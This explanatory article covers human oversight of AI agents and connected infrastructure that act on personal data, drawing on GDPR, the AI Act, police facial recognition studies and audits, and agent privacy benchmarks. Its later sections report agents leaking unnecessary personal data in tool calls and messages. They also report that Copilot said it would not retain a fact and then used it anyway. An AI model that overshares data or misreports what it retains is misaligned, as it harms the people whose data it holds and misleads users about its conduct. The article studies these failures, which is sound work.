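# Human oversight of AI agents and connected infrastructure that act on personal data

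## How agents and connected devices come to decide things about people

Human oversight of AI agents and connected infrastructure means monitoring, correcting and stopping software and devices that collect personal data and act on it. Examples include a smart meter that reports a household's electricity use and an office program that finds a trip in an employee's calendar and buys the tickets. Many of these systems act without a person deciding the individual case. Software can lower the heating in a flat or keep a door locked, and the person affected may never learn that the decision was automated.

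### The basic terms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines personal data in *Chapter I General provisions* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The link to the person can be indirect, for instance through location data or an online identifier. A meter reading without a name is therefore personal data if somebody can connect the meter to a flat and the flat to the one person who lives there.

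Connected infrastructure means networked sensors and controllable devices in homes, buildings, vehicles and streets, plus the platforms that run them. The sensors supply data, such as temperature readings or camera images. The controllable devices carry out physical actions on command, such as locking a door or opening a radiator valve.

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other programs or devices. A language model is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), by an engineer at the French data protection authority, cites an OECD report that found around ten definitions, and notes that the word once covered robot vacuum cleaners. Regulators now mostly have language models in mind. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence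 from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), includes them in its definition.

On its own, a language model only produces text. It affects the world through tool calls, which are requests to another program, service or device to fetch data or perform an action. Developers give the model a written description of each function it may use, such as one that unlocks a door and needs a door number. When a step requires that function, the model writes a request in the right format, other software passes it to the door system, and the result comes back to the model as input. According to Darous, most agents now make these connections through one shared standard, the Model Context Protocol from the AI company Anthropic.

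An automated decision is a decision about a person that a system makes. Data protection law restricts some of these decisions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. Plenty of automation falls outside that restriction, such as the AEPD's example of an agent that searches the web for events, summarises them and sends them to employees according to their declared interests.

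### From a reading to an action, and round again

Agents and connected devices repeat the same cycle. They perceive, infer, decide, act and remember, and they use what they remember in the next round. *ICO tech futures* (2026), a foresight report from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a similar list of four capabilities for agents: perception, planning, action, and learning and memory.

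Planning, in that list, includes both inference and decision, which need separate names because either can go wrong without the other. An inference is a claim about the world, such as that nobody is home or that a visitor is a stranger. A decision is a choice about what to do in response. A system can correctly infer that the woman at the door is a stranger and still wrongly decide to keep her out, because she is the replacement nurse. It can also apply a sensible policy to a false inference. An overseer who sees only the proposed action ("keep door 2 locked") cannot tell these cases apart.

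Inference also produces new personal data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the same report, warns that agents may create such data quickly and in large amounts. If a system concludes from meter readings that a tenant is away, the tenant's file now contains a claim, true or false, that the tenant never supplied and probably does not know about.

Errors grow as the cycle repeats. The AEPD gives an example in which an agent sends a database a badly written query, gets back incomplete records, treats them as complete, draws a wrong inference and starts the wrong tasks. If the agent stores the inference in its memory, which holds information for the current task or later ones, the error can spoil decisions unrelated to the original query.

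### A thermostat, a score and an agent

A thermostat does very little between measuring and acting. It measures 18 degrees, compares that with the 20 degrees set on the dial and switches the boiler on. Somebody wrote the rule in advance, and anyone who knows it can predict what the device will do. If the flat is too cold, the fault is in the rule, the setting or the equipment, and fixing it once corrects every later case.

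A scoring system evaluates people but leaves the final decision to someone else. Suppose a housing office uses one to estimate how likely each tenant is to miss the next rent payment. The GDPR's *General provisions* call this profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their reliability or economic situation. The system doesn't send letters or end leases. Formally, an official reads the score and decides what to do. But an official with eighty files to review in one afternoon may simply follow the score, in which case the system has in practice decided most of the cases.

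An agent gets a goal instead of a procedure. *The Future of Agentic AI*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of its users. An agent told to reduce rent arrears might look through the ledger, check which tenants answered earlier letters, and draft a payment plan for one tenant and a warning for another, without anyone having specified those steps.

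The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, notes that a small variation, such as a delay in another program's reply, can make an agent take a different sequence of steps the next time it runs. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of future behaviour for an agent than for a thermostat. The AEPD attributes this variability to loose control over the agent's sources, software versions and memory, and does not consider it inherent in agents.

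These kinds of system overlap. An agent can follow a rigid coded plan or depend almost entirely on the model's output, and the ICO has seen chatbots with no external tools labelled "AI agents". People set limits even on the agents that depend most on the model. According to the AEPD, an agent's behaviour depends on the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its objectives and chooses which tools it can access.

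### An apartment block run by an agent

In a hypothetical example, a company that owns a block of sixty rented flats buys an agent as a service from a software firm. The agent has access to the entrance cameras, electronic door readers, smart meters, heating valves, rent ledger and outgoing mail. The owner wants lower heating bills, a front door that opens for people with business in the building, and fewer tenants in arrears. This is a modest extrapolation, because people the ICO consulted expected agents to come to manage complex systems of connected devices, and gave a building as an example.

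For example, an agent that controls a building's heating might infer that the tenant of flat 14 is away because her meter has shown almost no electricity use for three days. It turns her radiators down to 15 degrees, but she is at home in bed with flu. The agent affected her data even before it changed the temperature, because it recorded the flat as empty in the building's records, where the information could be useful to a burglar.

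A man rings at the front door and holds a parcel up to the camera. The agent checks the image and the time against the deliveries that tenants have announced, finds no match and leaves the door locked, so he cannot get in. The system also keeps his picture and the time of his visit. He is a bystander, a person whose data a system captures or uses although he did not choose or install it, and he has no lease, account or app through which to object.

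The ledger also shows that the tenant in flat 14 is two months behind on rent, so the agent writes to her. A friendly reminder of the debt does not change her legal position, but a formal notice does, because it starts a period after which the owner may end the lease. The agent makes nearly the same tool call for either letter, with a different template.

An agent can also carry information from one task into another. An agent that handles both heating and arrears could find its earlier note that flat 14 is empty, conclude that the tenant has moved out without paying, and choose the notice over the reminder. A separate heating controller and accounts program would not have shared that note. The AEPD recommends keeping an agent's memory for different purposes in separate compartments, and the ICO lists the reuse of information for a new purpose among the risks of more capable agents.

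### Two laws and four roles

Two EU laws, the GDPR and the AI Act, supply many of the rules. The GDPR covers most of what organisations do with personal data, whatever technology they use. It places duties on them, gives people rights over their data and restricts certain automated decisions. EU lawmakers are revising it. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Act bases its rules on the risk a system poses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, to systems with minimal or no risk. The EU published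 the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Its rules for a list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. *Article 3* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

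In the apartment block, the owner is both controller and deployer. The software firm is the provider and, as long as it runs the service on the owner's instructions, a processor. If it trained its own models on the camera footage for its own purposes, it would be a controller for that use. A tenant who has her own agent argue with the landlord about the heating is not a deployer, because personal use is exempt. The agent holds none of these roles. The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if some would like to blame the software for errors.

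### Where a person can stand

One form of oversight is approval before action, often called human in the loop, in which a person must agree before the system acts. The ICO gives the example of an agent that can spend up to a set amount but must ask permission to spend more. In the apartment block, the agent could send reminders on its own, but the property manager would have to approve every formal notice.

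A person can also supervise the system during operation, an arrangement known as human on the loop. The system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The ICO reports that many current agents allow this, for instance by letting the user watch the agent move through a web browser. A caretaker with a live view of the front door and a button to open it would have this role. The regulator is unsure whether organisations can keep up this supervision as they run more agents, and suggests they may need other agents to do it.

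The last point at which a person can step in is after the system has decided. In human review, someone re-examines the decision, usually because the person affected has asked for it. The tenant in flat 14 would write back to say that she is neither absent nor gone, and someone at the company would look at her case again. Staff can also check a sample of finished cases without waiting for complaints.

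Designers can easily leave out the people who encounter an agent's decision only afterwards. The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice and describes four settings: the agent proposes and the human acts, the two work together, the agent acts but consults the human or needs approval, or the agent acts while the human observes. In all four, the human is someone who works with the agent, not someone like the tenant who opens the letter a week later or the man with the parcel.

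Putting a person in an oversight position does not guarantee that they affect the outcome. If a property manager approves forty notices between two phone calls, the tenants get the same letters they would have got without him. The AEPD expects agents to make this problem worse, since their speed and complexity intensify automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A caretaker who sees the man with the parcel and presses the button does affect the outcome for him. The question for any of these arrangements is therefore when a human's presence changes what happens to the person affected.

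## What sensors reveal and how a reading becomes an action

A person can correct an automated action only if they can intervene between the measurement and its effect. In connected infrastructure, that interval may last a few seconds, and the process often runs through machines owned by several companies.

### From the sensor to the valve

The agent turned down the radiator in flat 14 of the apartment block after wrongly inferring that the tenant was away. The chain starts at the electricity meter, which measures the power flowing into the flat. A chip in the meter, or in a small hub in the hallway, adds up the raw measurements and discards most of them, because sending everything would take too much bandwidth. The hub then sends a total, say every fifteen minutes, to a platform, which is a server run by the device maker or the building's software firm. The platform looks up the meter's serial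 number, finds that it belongs to flat 14 and stores the total with the earlier ones.

The system first draws a conclusion about a person at this point, when a program on the platform compares the last three days with the flat's usual pattern and labels the flat "unoccupied". A rule or an agent then picks a response, and the platform sends a command to the actuator, the part that does the physical work. Here the actuator is a small motor that turns the radiator valve to the setting for 15 degrees.

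The valve receives a target temperature without the reason for it. A caretaker who checks the cold radiator will find a working valve at a valid setting. He could discover the mistake only from the platform's log, and only if someone had configured it to record the inference as well as the command.

Locks and traffic signals rely on similar chains from reading to action, but the timing differs. A front-door lock responds to a visitor within a few seconds, so nobody has time to study the evidence first. At a junction, a detector counts approaching cars and a controller in a roadside cabinet lengthens their green light, sometimes without sending anything to a central platform. This makes pedestrians wait longer, although nobody decided to delay any particular person.

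When a police face recognition system flags someone, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Researchers, regulators and inspectors have examined this process in the UK, so there is evidence of how it works in practice.

### Picking a face out of a crowd

Video analysis software finds people, vehicles and other objects in each frame and follows them from one frame to the next. That is enough to count visitors or detect somebody lying on a floor. To identify people, face recognition software locates a face and converts it into a list of numbers, using a method that produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person. It then compares the list with those of known people and scores the similarity.

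British police use facial recognition both live and after the event. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live recognition in March 2026. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and the system compares them with a watch list of people the police are looking for. In retrospective recognition, an officer takes a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, and searches for similar faces in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, an operator checks them, and any match goes to an investigator.

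A live system raises an alert only when the score passes a threshold that the force has set. Essex Police explain in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that a higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. So no single figure describes accuracy. The true-positive identification rate is the share of passers-by on the watch list whom the system finds. The false-positive identification rate is the share of all other passers-by whom it wrongly flags.

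Two studies of the Corsight software that Essex Police uses produced very different figures for the share of people on a watch list that it finds. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the software on footage from earlier police tests. With a watch list of 18,000 images, the software found 89% of the people on the list and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the threshold the force was using, the software found 50.7% of those on the list, and false alerts were extremely rare.

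The laboratory's number is useful for comparing products because the laboratory had tested another company's software on the same footage. The Cambridge number is probably the better guide to what happened in Chelmsford. Essex Police say both studies found that environmental conditions affected performance, so neither figure will apply exactly to a different street in different weather.

The studies also produced different results on bias. In Cambridge's test, the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, and men than women. In the laboratory's test, it correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Essex Police write that neither study found evidence of disproportionate misidentification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report as Wilding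 and Booth describe it. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black, and the researchers thought chance alone an unlikely explanation. If errors were equally likely for everyone, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time, though six cases is a very small number to judge from.

Essex paused its deployments after the Cambridge findings and took advice on the threshold from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 without exceptional need. The force settled on 55. A few people in an office made that choice, which affects every later alert, and the officer beside the van cannot change it. The threshold is also easy to get wrong. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had earlier pointed out that Essex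 took its planned threshold from tests of a different company's algorithm.

### Nine wanted people and a hundred others

Even a very low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, because almost nobody in a crowd is on a watch list. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the list. The system correctly flags 90% of the 10, so it finds 9 and misses one. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, or about 100 people. Officers receive about 109 alerts, and roughly one in twelve is correct.

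The 0.1% in this example is realistic as an upper bound. Essex Police cite a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, so a system that only just met it would do about this badly. The laboratory's results for the Essex software are much better, and applying them to the same crowd shows how much depends on the false-positive rate and the length of the list:

| Case | Wanted people found | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
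|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Laboratory test, 18,000 images on the list | 89% | 0.017% | 9 | 17 | 34% |
| Laboratory test, 1,800 images on the list | 89% | 0.002% | 9 | 2 | 82% |

A shorter watchlist contains fewer people whom a passer-by might resemble. Shortening the list therefore protects people in the crowd more than telling officers to be careful does, but it also means looking for fewer suspects.

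Police figures from street use look better still. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, an imbalance the force called statistically insignificant. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, cameras scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests. If all of those people were on the watch list, at least 37 in every 100,000 faces belonged to wanted people, nearly four times the share in the worked example. The same camera will have a higher ratio of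 true to false alerts in places where a larger share of passers-by are wanted.

Operational counts cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, which is why the Cambridge researchers needed actors. The counts may also miss some false alerts. After Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, and officers made 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. These figures come from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If officers stopped nobody after the other 30 alerts, it is unclear how anyone could know those alerts were correct.

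### Reading a household from its electricity

A home's electricity readings can show when the household gets up. A kettle draws two or three kilowatts for a few minutes, a fridge switches on and off around the clock, and an electric shower draws a large, steady load in the morning. Software can separate these patterns in the reading for the whole home, a technique called load disaggregation. It can also detect whether anyone is home without identifying appliances, by looking for the irregular switching that people cause.

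In *Household Occupancy Monitoring Using Electricity Meters* (2015), Kleiminger, Beckel and Santini tested how well electricity data reveals whether anyone is home. They used data from a few Swiss homes whose residents had also recorded when they were in, and trained programs on 35 features of the data, such as how often appliances switched on or off. The programs were correct between 83% and 94% of the time. The study is over a decade old, but its purpose was the same as in flat 14, which was to identify when a heating system could save energy.

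Those percentages should be compared with the score of a program that always answers "home". If somebody is at home 80% of the time, that program is right 80% of the time without reading the meter. There were also few homes, and their meters supplied a reading every second. Meters that report every fifteen or thirty minutes combine the kettle's electricity use with that of everything else, so a landlord with ordinary billing data should expect lower accuracy. An ill or sleeping person uses hardly any electricity, so a program that is right nine times out of ten on average can still regularly conclude that a tenant with flu is out.

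Over a longer period, even coarse data such as half-hourly totals can reveal late nights, a new night shift or a fortnight's holiday. The heating can run without that history, but a platform that keeps it has a record of a household's habits that any agent with access can search.

### Detecting people by radio

Wi-Fi sensing works because human bodies reflect and absorb radio waves. A router's signal reaches a laptop both directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The laptop already measures how these paths distort the signal, because it must correct the distortion to read the data. When somebody crosses the room, the measurements change. Software can use these changes to detect movement, and with finer analysis breathing, even through a wall and in the dark.

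In *BFId* (2025), Todt, Morsbach and Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany used Wi-Fi to identify individuals. Their method relies on beamforming feedback, which connected devices routinely send to the router so that it can aim its signal at them. The feedback is unencrypted, so anyone in range can record it. The researchers recorded 197 participants walking through the signal and trained a model to tell them apart. The model identified the right participant almost every time, including from different angles and with different ways of walking. The participants did not need to carry a device.

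Nearly perfect accuracy among 197 known people does not show that the model could recognise strangers in a stairwell. It must first learn from recordings labelled with each person's identity, and it can identify only those people. Moved furniture, another router or three neighbours coming home together would make the task harder. The base-rate arithmetic applies here too, since most people who pass a router on a busy street are of no interest to whoever is monitoring it.

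Simple motion detection is already in use outside the laboratory. In 2025 the US cable company Comcast began offering customers a feature that detects movement between the router and stationary devices such as a printer, and sends an alert to the customer's phone. The customer can choose to switch it on, but a cleaner or visiting friend has no such choice. Nor can visitors see that the feature is on, because the router looks the same as before.

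### No file, no screen, no moment of decision

An official who refuses a benefit has a named file, a screen that shows the evidence and a moment when they press a button. A supervisor can sit next to them, and a reviewer can reopen the file. Connected infrastructure may offer none of this. The roadside controller holds no file on the pedestrian, and the radiator valve has no screen. The heating software re-estimates occupancy every few minutes. Over three days it may have estimated hundreds of times that flat 14 was empty, and an overseer would have to choose which of those estimates to question.

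The platform could record each change of state and the readings behind it, and alert a person before lowering a flat below 17 degrees. But more logging means more personal data about people who never asked for it. Police face recognition involves the same conflict. In Croydon, the system deleted the images of people who matched nobody, which protects nearly all of the 470,000 people but also means that nobody can check whom it missed.

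The ICO took the view in 2019 that scanning a face for live recognition is sensitive processing even if the system finds no match and soon deletes the data, according to Fox Rothschild's *United Kingdom issues guidance on law enforcement use of facial recognition* (2019). In practice, people cannot avoid a camera on the pavement outside their own station or in the entrance hall of their own building, though a passer-by could in theory take another street. Whatever rights people have are of little use until they know a sensor was there.

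### What runs today and what is still a plan

Agents have reached homes first. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on language models, in February 2025 and began giving US customers access the following month. Google began early access to Gemini for Home, which replaces the older assistant on its speakers and displays, that October. Both can turn a loosely worded request into commands for lights, locks and thermostats. Home Assistant, an open-source program, has let users connect language models to their devices since 2024 and requires them to choose which devices the model may control. In all these products the account holder sets the limits, but the agent's actions may affect someone else, such as a person whose bedroom is too cold.

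An agent that controls a whole building's doors, heating and correspondence is still closer to a forecast, like the one in the ICO's foresight report, than to an existing system. In city traffic, Google's Green Light is a recommendation system that analyses driving patterns and suggests new signal timings, and the city's engineers decide whether to adopt them.

Police use facial recognition cameras daily, though the live systems match faces against a list and do not plan steps as an agent would. The Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, moved the cameras from vans to lampposts. Police could monitor the feeds remotely, but they switched the cameras on only when officers were on the ground, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. This operating rule leaves the final step to a person, but the equipment would work without it. The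 Metropolitan Police plan to keep using the static cameras, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the full evaluation of the pilot has not come out.

Police use of live facial recognition is expanding, partly through a planned increase to 50 vans that the home secretary announced in January 2026. On 4 November the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog does not exist yet. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court found the force's existing policy compatible with human rights law. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, largely prohibits police from using the technology live in public spaces.

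### The regulator's audits of police forces

The ICO published the results of audits of five police forces in England and Wales on 18 August 2026. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them in full or in part, as Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that compliance "remains inconsistent overall".

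The ICO put management first on its list of improvements. It wants clear senior oversight and accountability, training for the staff who use face recognition, and staff who understand their roles. It also asks forces to record what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it. They should take images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources, delete them on time, and check their systems for accuracy and bias. Sayssa (2026), in *What happened in August in Privacy and AI?*, adds that the forces had generally documented a lawful basis for their use of face recognition, so their legal paperwork was in better shape than their supervision of staff.

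An audit of Leicestershire Police, which had used retrospective face recognition in some form since 2015, illustrates a training gap. According to Biometric Update, the ICO recommended technical training for the force's data protection and privacy staff, the people who are supposed to question the system. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO argues that forces must fully understand the systems they rely on, and that a force which gets governance wrong is unlikely to get face recognition right.

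An audit of governance can miss a fault in the software. The ICO's audit of South Wales and Gwent police gave a high level of assurance and found that trained staff kept decisions from being fully automated, but did not focus on the technology, as Biometric Update notes in *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. A few months later, the Home Office disclosed that the algorithm used to search the national database was, in some circumstances, more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. The ICO learned of this only days before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The association of elected police and crime commissioners in England and Wales (APCC) said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but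 that this was "more by luck than design".

*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was better for live recognition than for retrospective searches. This is surprising if oversight is easier at a desk, where a retrospective search has a file, a screen and two people who check the match. It may be because a live deployment is a planned event with a van and assigned officers, while a database search is a small step that no manager watches in an ordinary investigation.

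Those checks can fail. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators did not know that a retrospective facial recognition match is intelligence, a lead that needs further enquiries, and not evidence. Others did not always do enough to corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested one man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, and later checks did not prevent the arrest.

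## What AI agents do with the personal data they can reach

An AI agent in an office can read whatever its account can open, which may include email, calendars, customer records and meeting minutes, whereas a meter or a camera collects one kind of data. The agent may send parts of this data to a dozen outside services while working on a single request, and the person who made the request usually sees only the result.

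CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's advisory council on AI and digital policy, concludes that four GDPR principles still apply to AI agents, but that agents make each one harder to uphold. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Minimisation restricts the organisation to the data those purposes require. Accuracy requires data to be correct and up to date, and storage limitation forbids keeping it longer than necessary.

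### Where the data sits inside an agent

The language model that plans an agent's steps has no memory of its own, so at each step the surrounding software sends it a text containing the request, the results so far and anything else it may need. If the organisation rents the model from a supplier, all the personal data in that text goes to the supplier's servers. The AEPD warns that a model used for several purposes can accumulate a log of all of them, including data about people unconnected to any of the tasks.

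That text is the agent's working memory, which CIANum says the agent discards when the task ends. Persistent memory lasts from one task to the next and can hold facts about the user, records of earlier cases and rules the agent has worked out. The user can edit it, but the agent also adds to it automatically. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory that lasts across conversations. Activity logs also store data. Organisations need them to investigate errors, but the AEPD points out that they can also lead to close surveillance of the staff who use the agent.

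Credentials are the passwords and access tokens an agent uses to log in, either as the user or through a technical account. Some agents instead control the cursor and view the screen, which gives them access to everything the user can open.

In larger systems, one agent divides the work among several specialised agents. Each has its own working and persistent memory, and they may also share a memory. A single calendar entry can therefore be stored in several of these memories within minutes.

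### One business trip, step by step

In one of the AEPD's examples, an agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar and arranges it. The AEPD lists the services the agent contacts but not the data at each step. The table adds plausible data for an invented employee, who has a two-day meeting in Lisbon and a hospital appointment the morning after she returns.

| Step | What the agent reads | What leaves the organisation | What remains afterwards |
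|---|---|---|---|
| Find the trip | All her calendar entries for the week | The same entries, if a supplier runs the model | Working memory, perhaps the supplier's log |
| Look for hotels | Dates, city, her past preferences | Dates and city, perhaps her name or loyalty number | Search records at each hotel service |
| Check exchange rate, routes, weather and news | Dates and city | Dates and city | Little, if the services cannot link the query to her |
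| Choose | Offers, preferences, when she must be back | All of this, if a supplier runs the model | The reasons for the choice, in a log |
| Buy tickets and a room | Full name, date of birth, payment card | All three, to the airline, hotel or payment company that asks for them | Booking and payment records |
| Send her the plan | The whole itinerary | The itinerary, if an outside company runs the email | The email, perhaps a new "preference" in memory |

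The employee sees the email in the last row. The AEPD describes the earlier tool calls as "partial outputs" because each can send personal data outside, though none is the final result. The user and the organisation may both fail to notice them.

Nobody in Lisbon needs to know about the hospital appointment. The agent only needs to know that she must be home by that evening. But the entry has been in working memory since the first step, and the model could include it in any later request. For example, a note asking the hotel for an early breakfast "because of a hospital appointment the next day" would disclose health data.

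Some of an agent's calls to outside services disclose no personal data. If the agent requests an exchange rate and the service cannot link the request to anyone, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) considers that the service has no role under data protection law. A company that receives the user's name and dates is a processor or a controller in its own right.

### How much more agents share than they need to

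*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and compared the personal details in their tool calls with those each tool needed. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained at least one unnecessary personal detail. When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. Instructions to minimise personal data reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. Twenty requests is a small sample, and these models are now old.

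*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 scenarios. Each agent worked for a simulated user with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and three other applications, and had to send a message or create an entry. The researchers listed which items the agent must include and which it must leave out. The agent could see both kinds of item, and nobody was trying to trick it. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half.

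The researchers use these percentages to rank agents. They do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, which is easier than the test, because the researchers generated scenarios automatically and kept only those in which trial agents had both completed the task and leaked something. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one run, the user asked the agent to check the to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all twelve, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a severe leak, but one could also say the agent followed a careless instruction.

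The agents all faced the same scenarios, so disputed labels can't explain the differences between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in only 13.7%, so an agent can complete most tasks without oversharing. GPT-5.4 also had a low leak rate, 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in about a third of those it attempted. Claude's low leak rate may not hold when it has to click through the applications itself. In that setting, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or entry, though this is a small sample.

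*PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested agents on tasks with several steps and found that most leaks of personal data occurred on steps the agent completed successfully. An organisation that judges an agent only by whether the work gets done will miss these leaks. If the agent books a trip as asked, for example, nobody has a reason to open the log.

Splitting work among several agents makes some of the exposure harder to see. *AgentLeak* (2026) compared single agents with teams in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, using older models. The final output leaked private data in 27.2% of cases for teams and 43.2% for single agents, but including messages between agents and shared memory raised the teams' total exposure to 68.9%. An internal message is usually less harmful than an email to a stranger. Still, someone who checks only outgoing text would conclude that the team was safer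 and miss most of its exposure.

Better instructions substantially reduce leaks. Goel and Gurevych tested three sets of instructions on three agents. One set required the agent to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing. Among the tasks the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks. A separate filter that removed sensitive items from finished drafts also reduced leaks, but the share of drafts that contained everything required fell from 63% to 23%, because the filter had no information about what the task needed. A human reviewer who sees only the draft would also lack that information.

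### How memory carries data into other tasks

The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer future ones better. The customer supplied the data to settle one complaint, and the agent now uses it to answer complaints from other customers. This is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, and the organisation has to ask whether the agent must store names and personal details at all, or only a description of the problem and its solution.

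An agent handling an employee's business trip might store the note "must be home in the evening, hospital" as a travel preference. If a manager asks the same agent months later who could take on a project with a lot of travel, the agent could leave the employee out, and neither she nor the manager would know why.

The AEPD recommends separate memory compartments, which can be divided by purpose, case or user. The opposite design is a single store from which the agent picks what is relevant. Filtering what the agent can use from that store helps, but it protects less than never storing the data together. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested a filter that decides which memories may enter the working context. On their development tests, it reduced leakage from one area of life into another by up to 29.5 percentage points. On an outside benchmark, which also counted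 other failures such as flattering the user, the two versions of the filter reduced failures by only 6.7 and 8.8 points.

Memory can also make an agent's records less accurate, because the agent can record its own guesses as facts. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated a user with 24 personal attributes who talked to a support agent over several sessions. The agent answered better when it consulted its memory, but more of the attributes could also be inferred correctly from the accumulated record, and the difference grew with each session. The agent's replies often assumed something about the user. The assumption entered the record if the user confirmed it or didn't object, so a wrong guess can be recorded in the same way.

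Real people may object more often than simulated ones. However, when the researchers told the agent not to state or assume personal attributes, the amount that could be inferred fell to about the level without memory, and the answers kept most of their improvement.

With several agents, correcting personal data may not be enough. CIANum warns that the agents' memories can become inconsistent, so that one holds the new address and another the old one, and either may pass its version on.

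### Why deleting a file may not delete the data

CIANum describes a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily check whether the contents remain in the agent's memories, and if they do, the agent may keep using them. Storage limitation then fails even though the user did everything the software allowed.

Much of an agent's memory is text that the model wrote itself. When new messages arrive, the software retrieves related memories and shows them to the model, which writes new memories from both. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 of these derived memories. Deleting the original message does not delete the memories derived from it, and further copies can survive in index files and backups. One version of mem0, a memory program for agents, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history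 table.

Commercial assistants can also keep using personal data after being told to forget it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it would not retain the fact but later referred to it, because the chat history still contained it. ChatGPT also brought up a fact it had been told to forget. In Gemini, deleting individual prompts did not remove information that the model's replies had repeated or implied.

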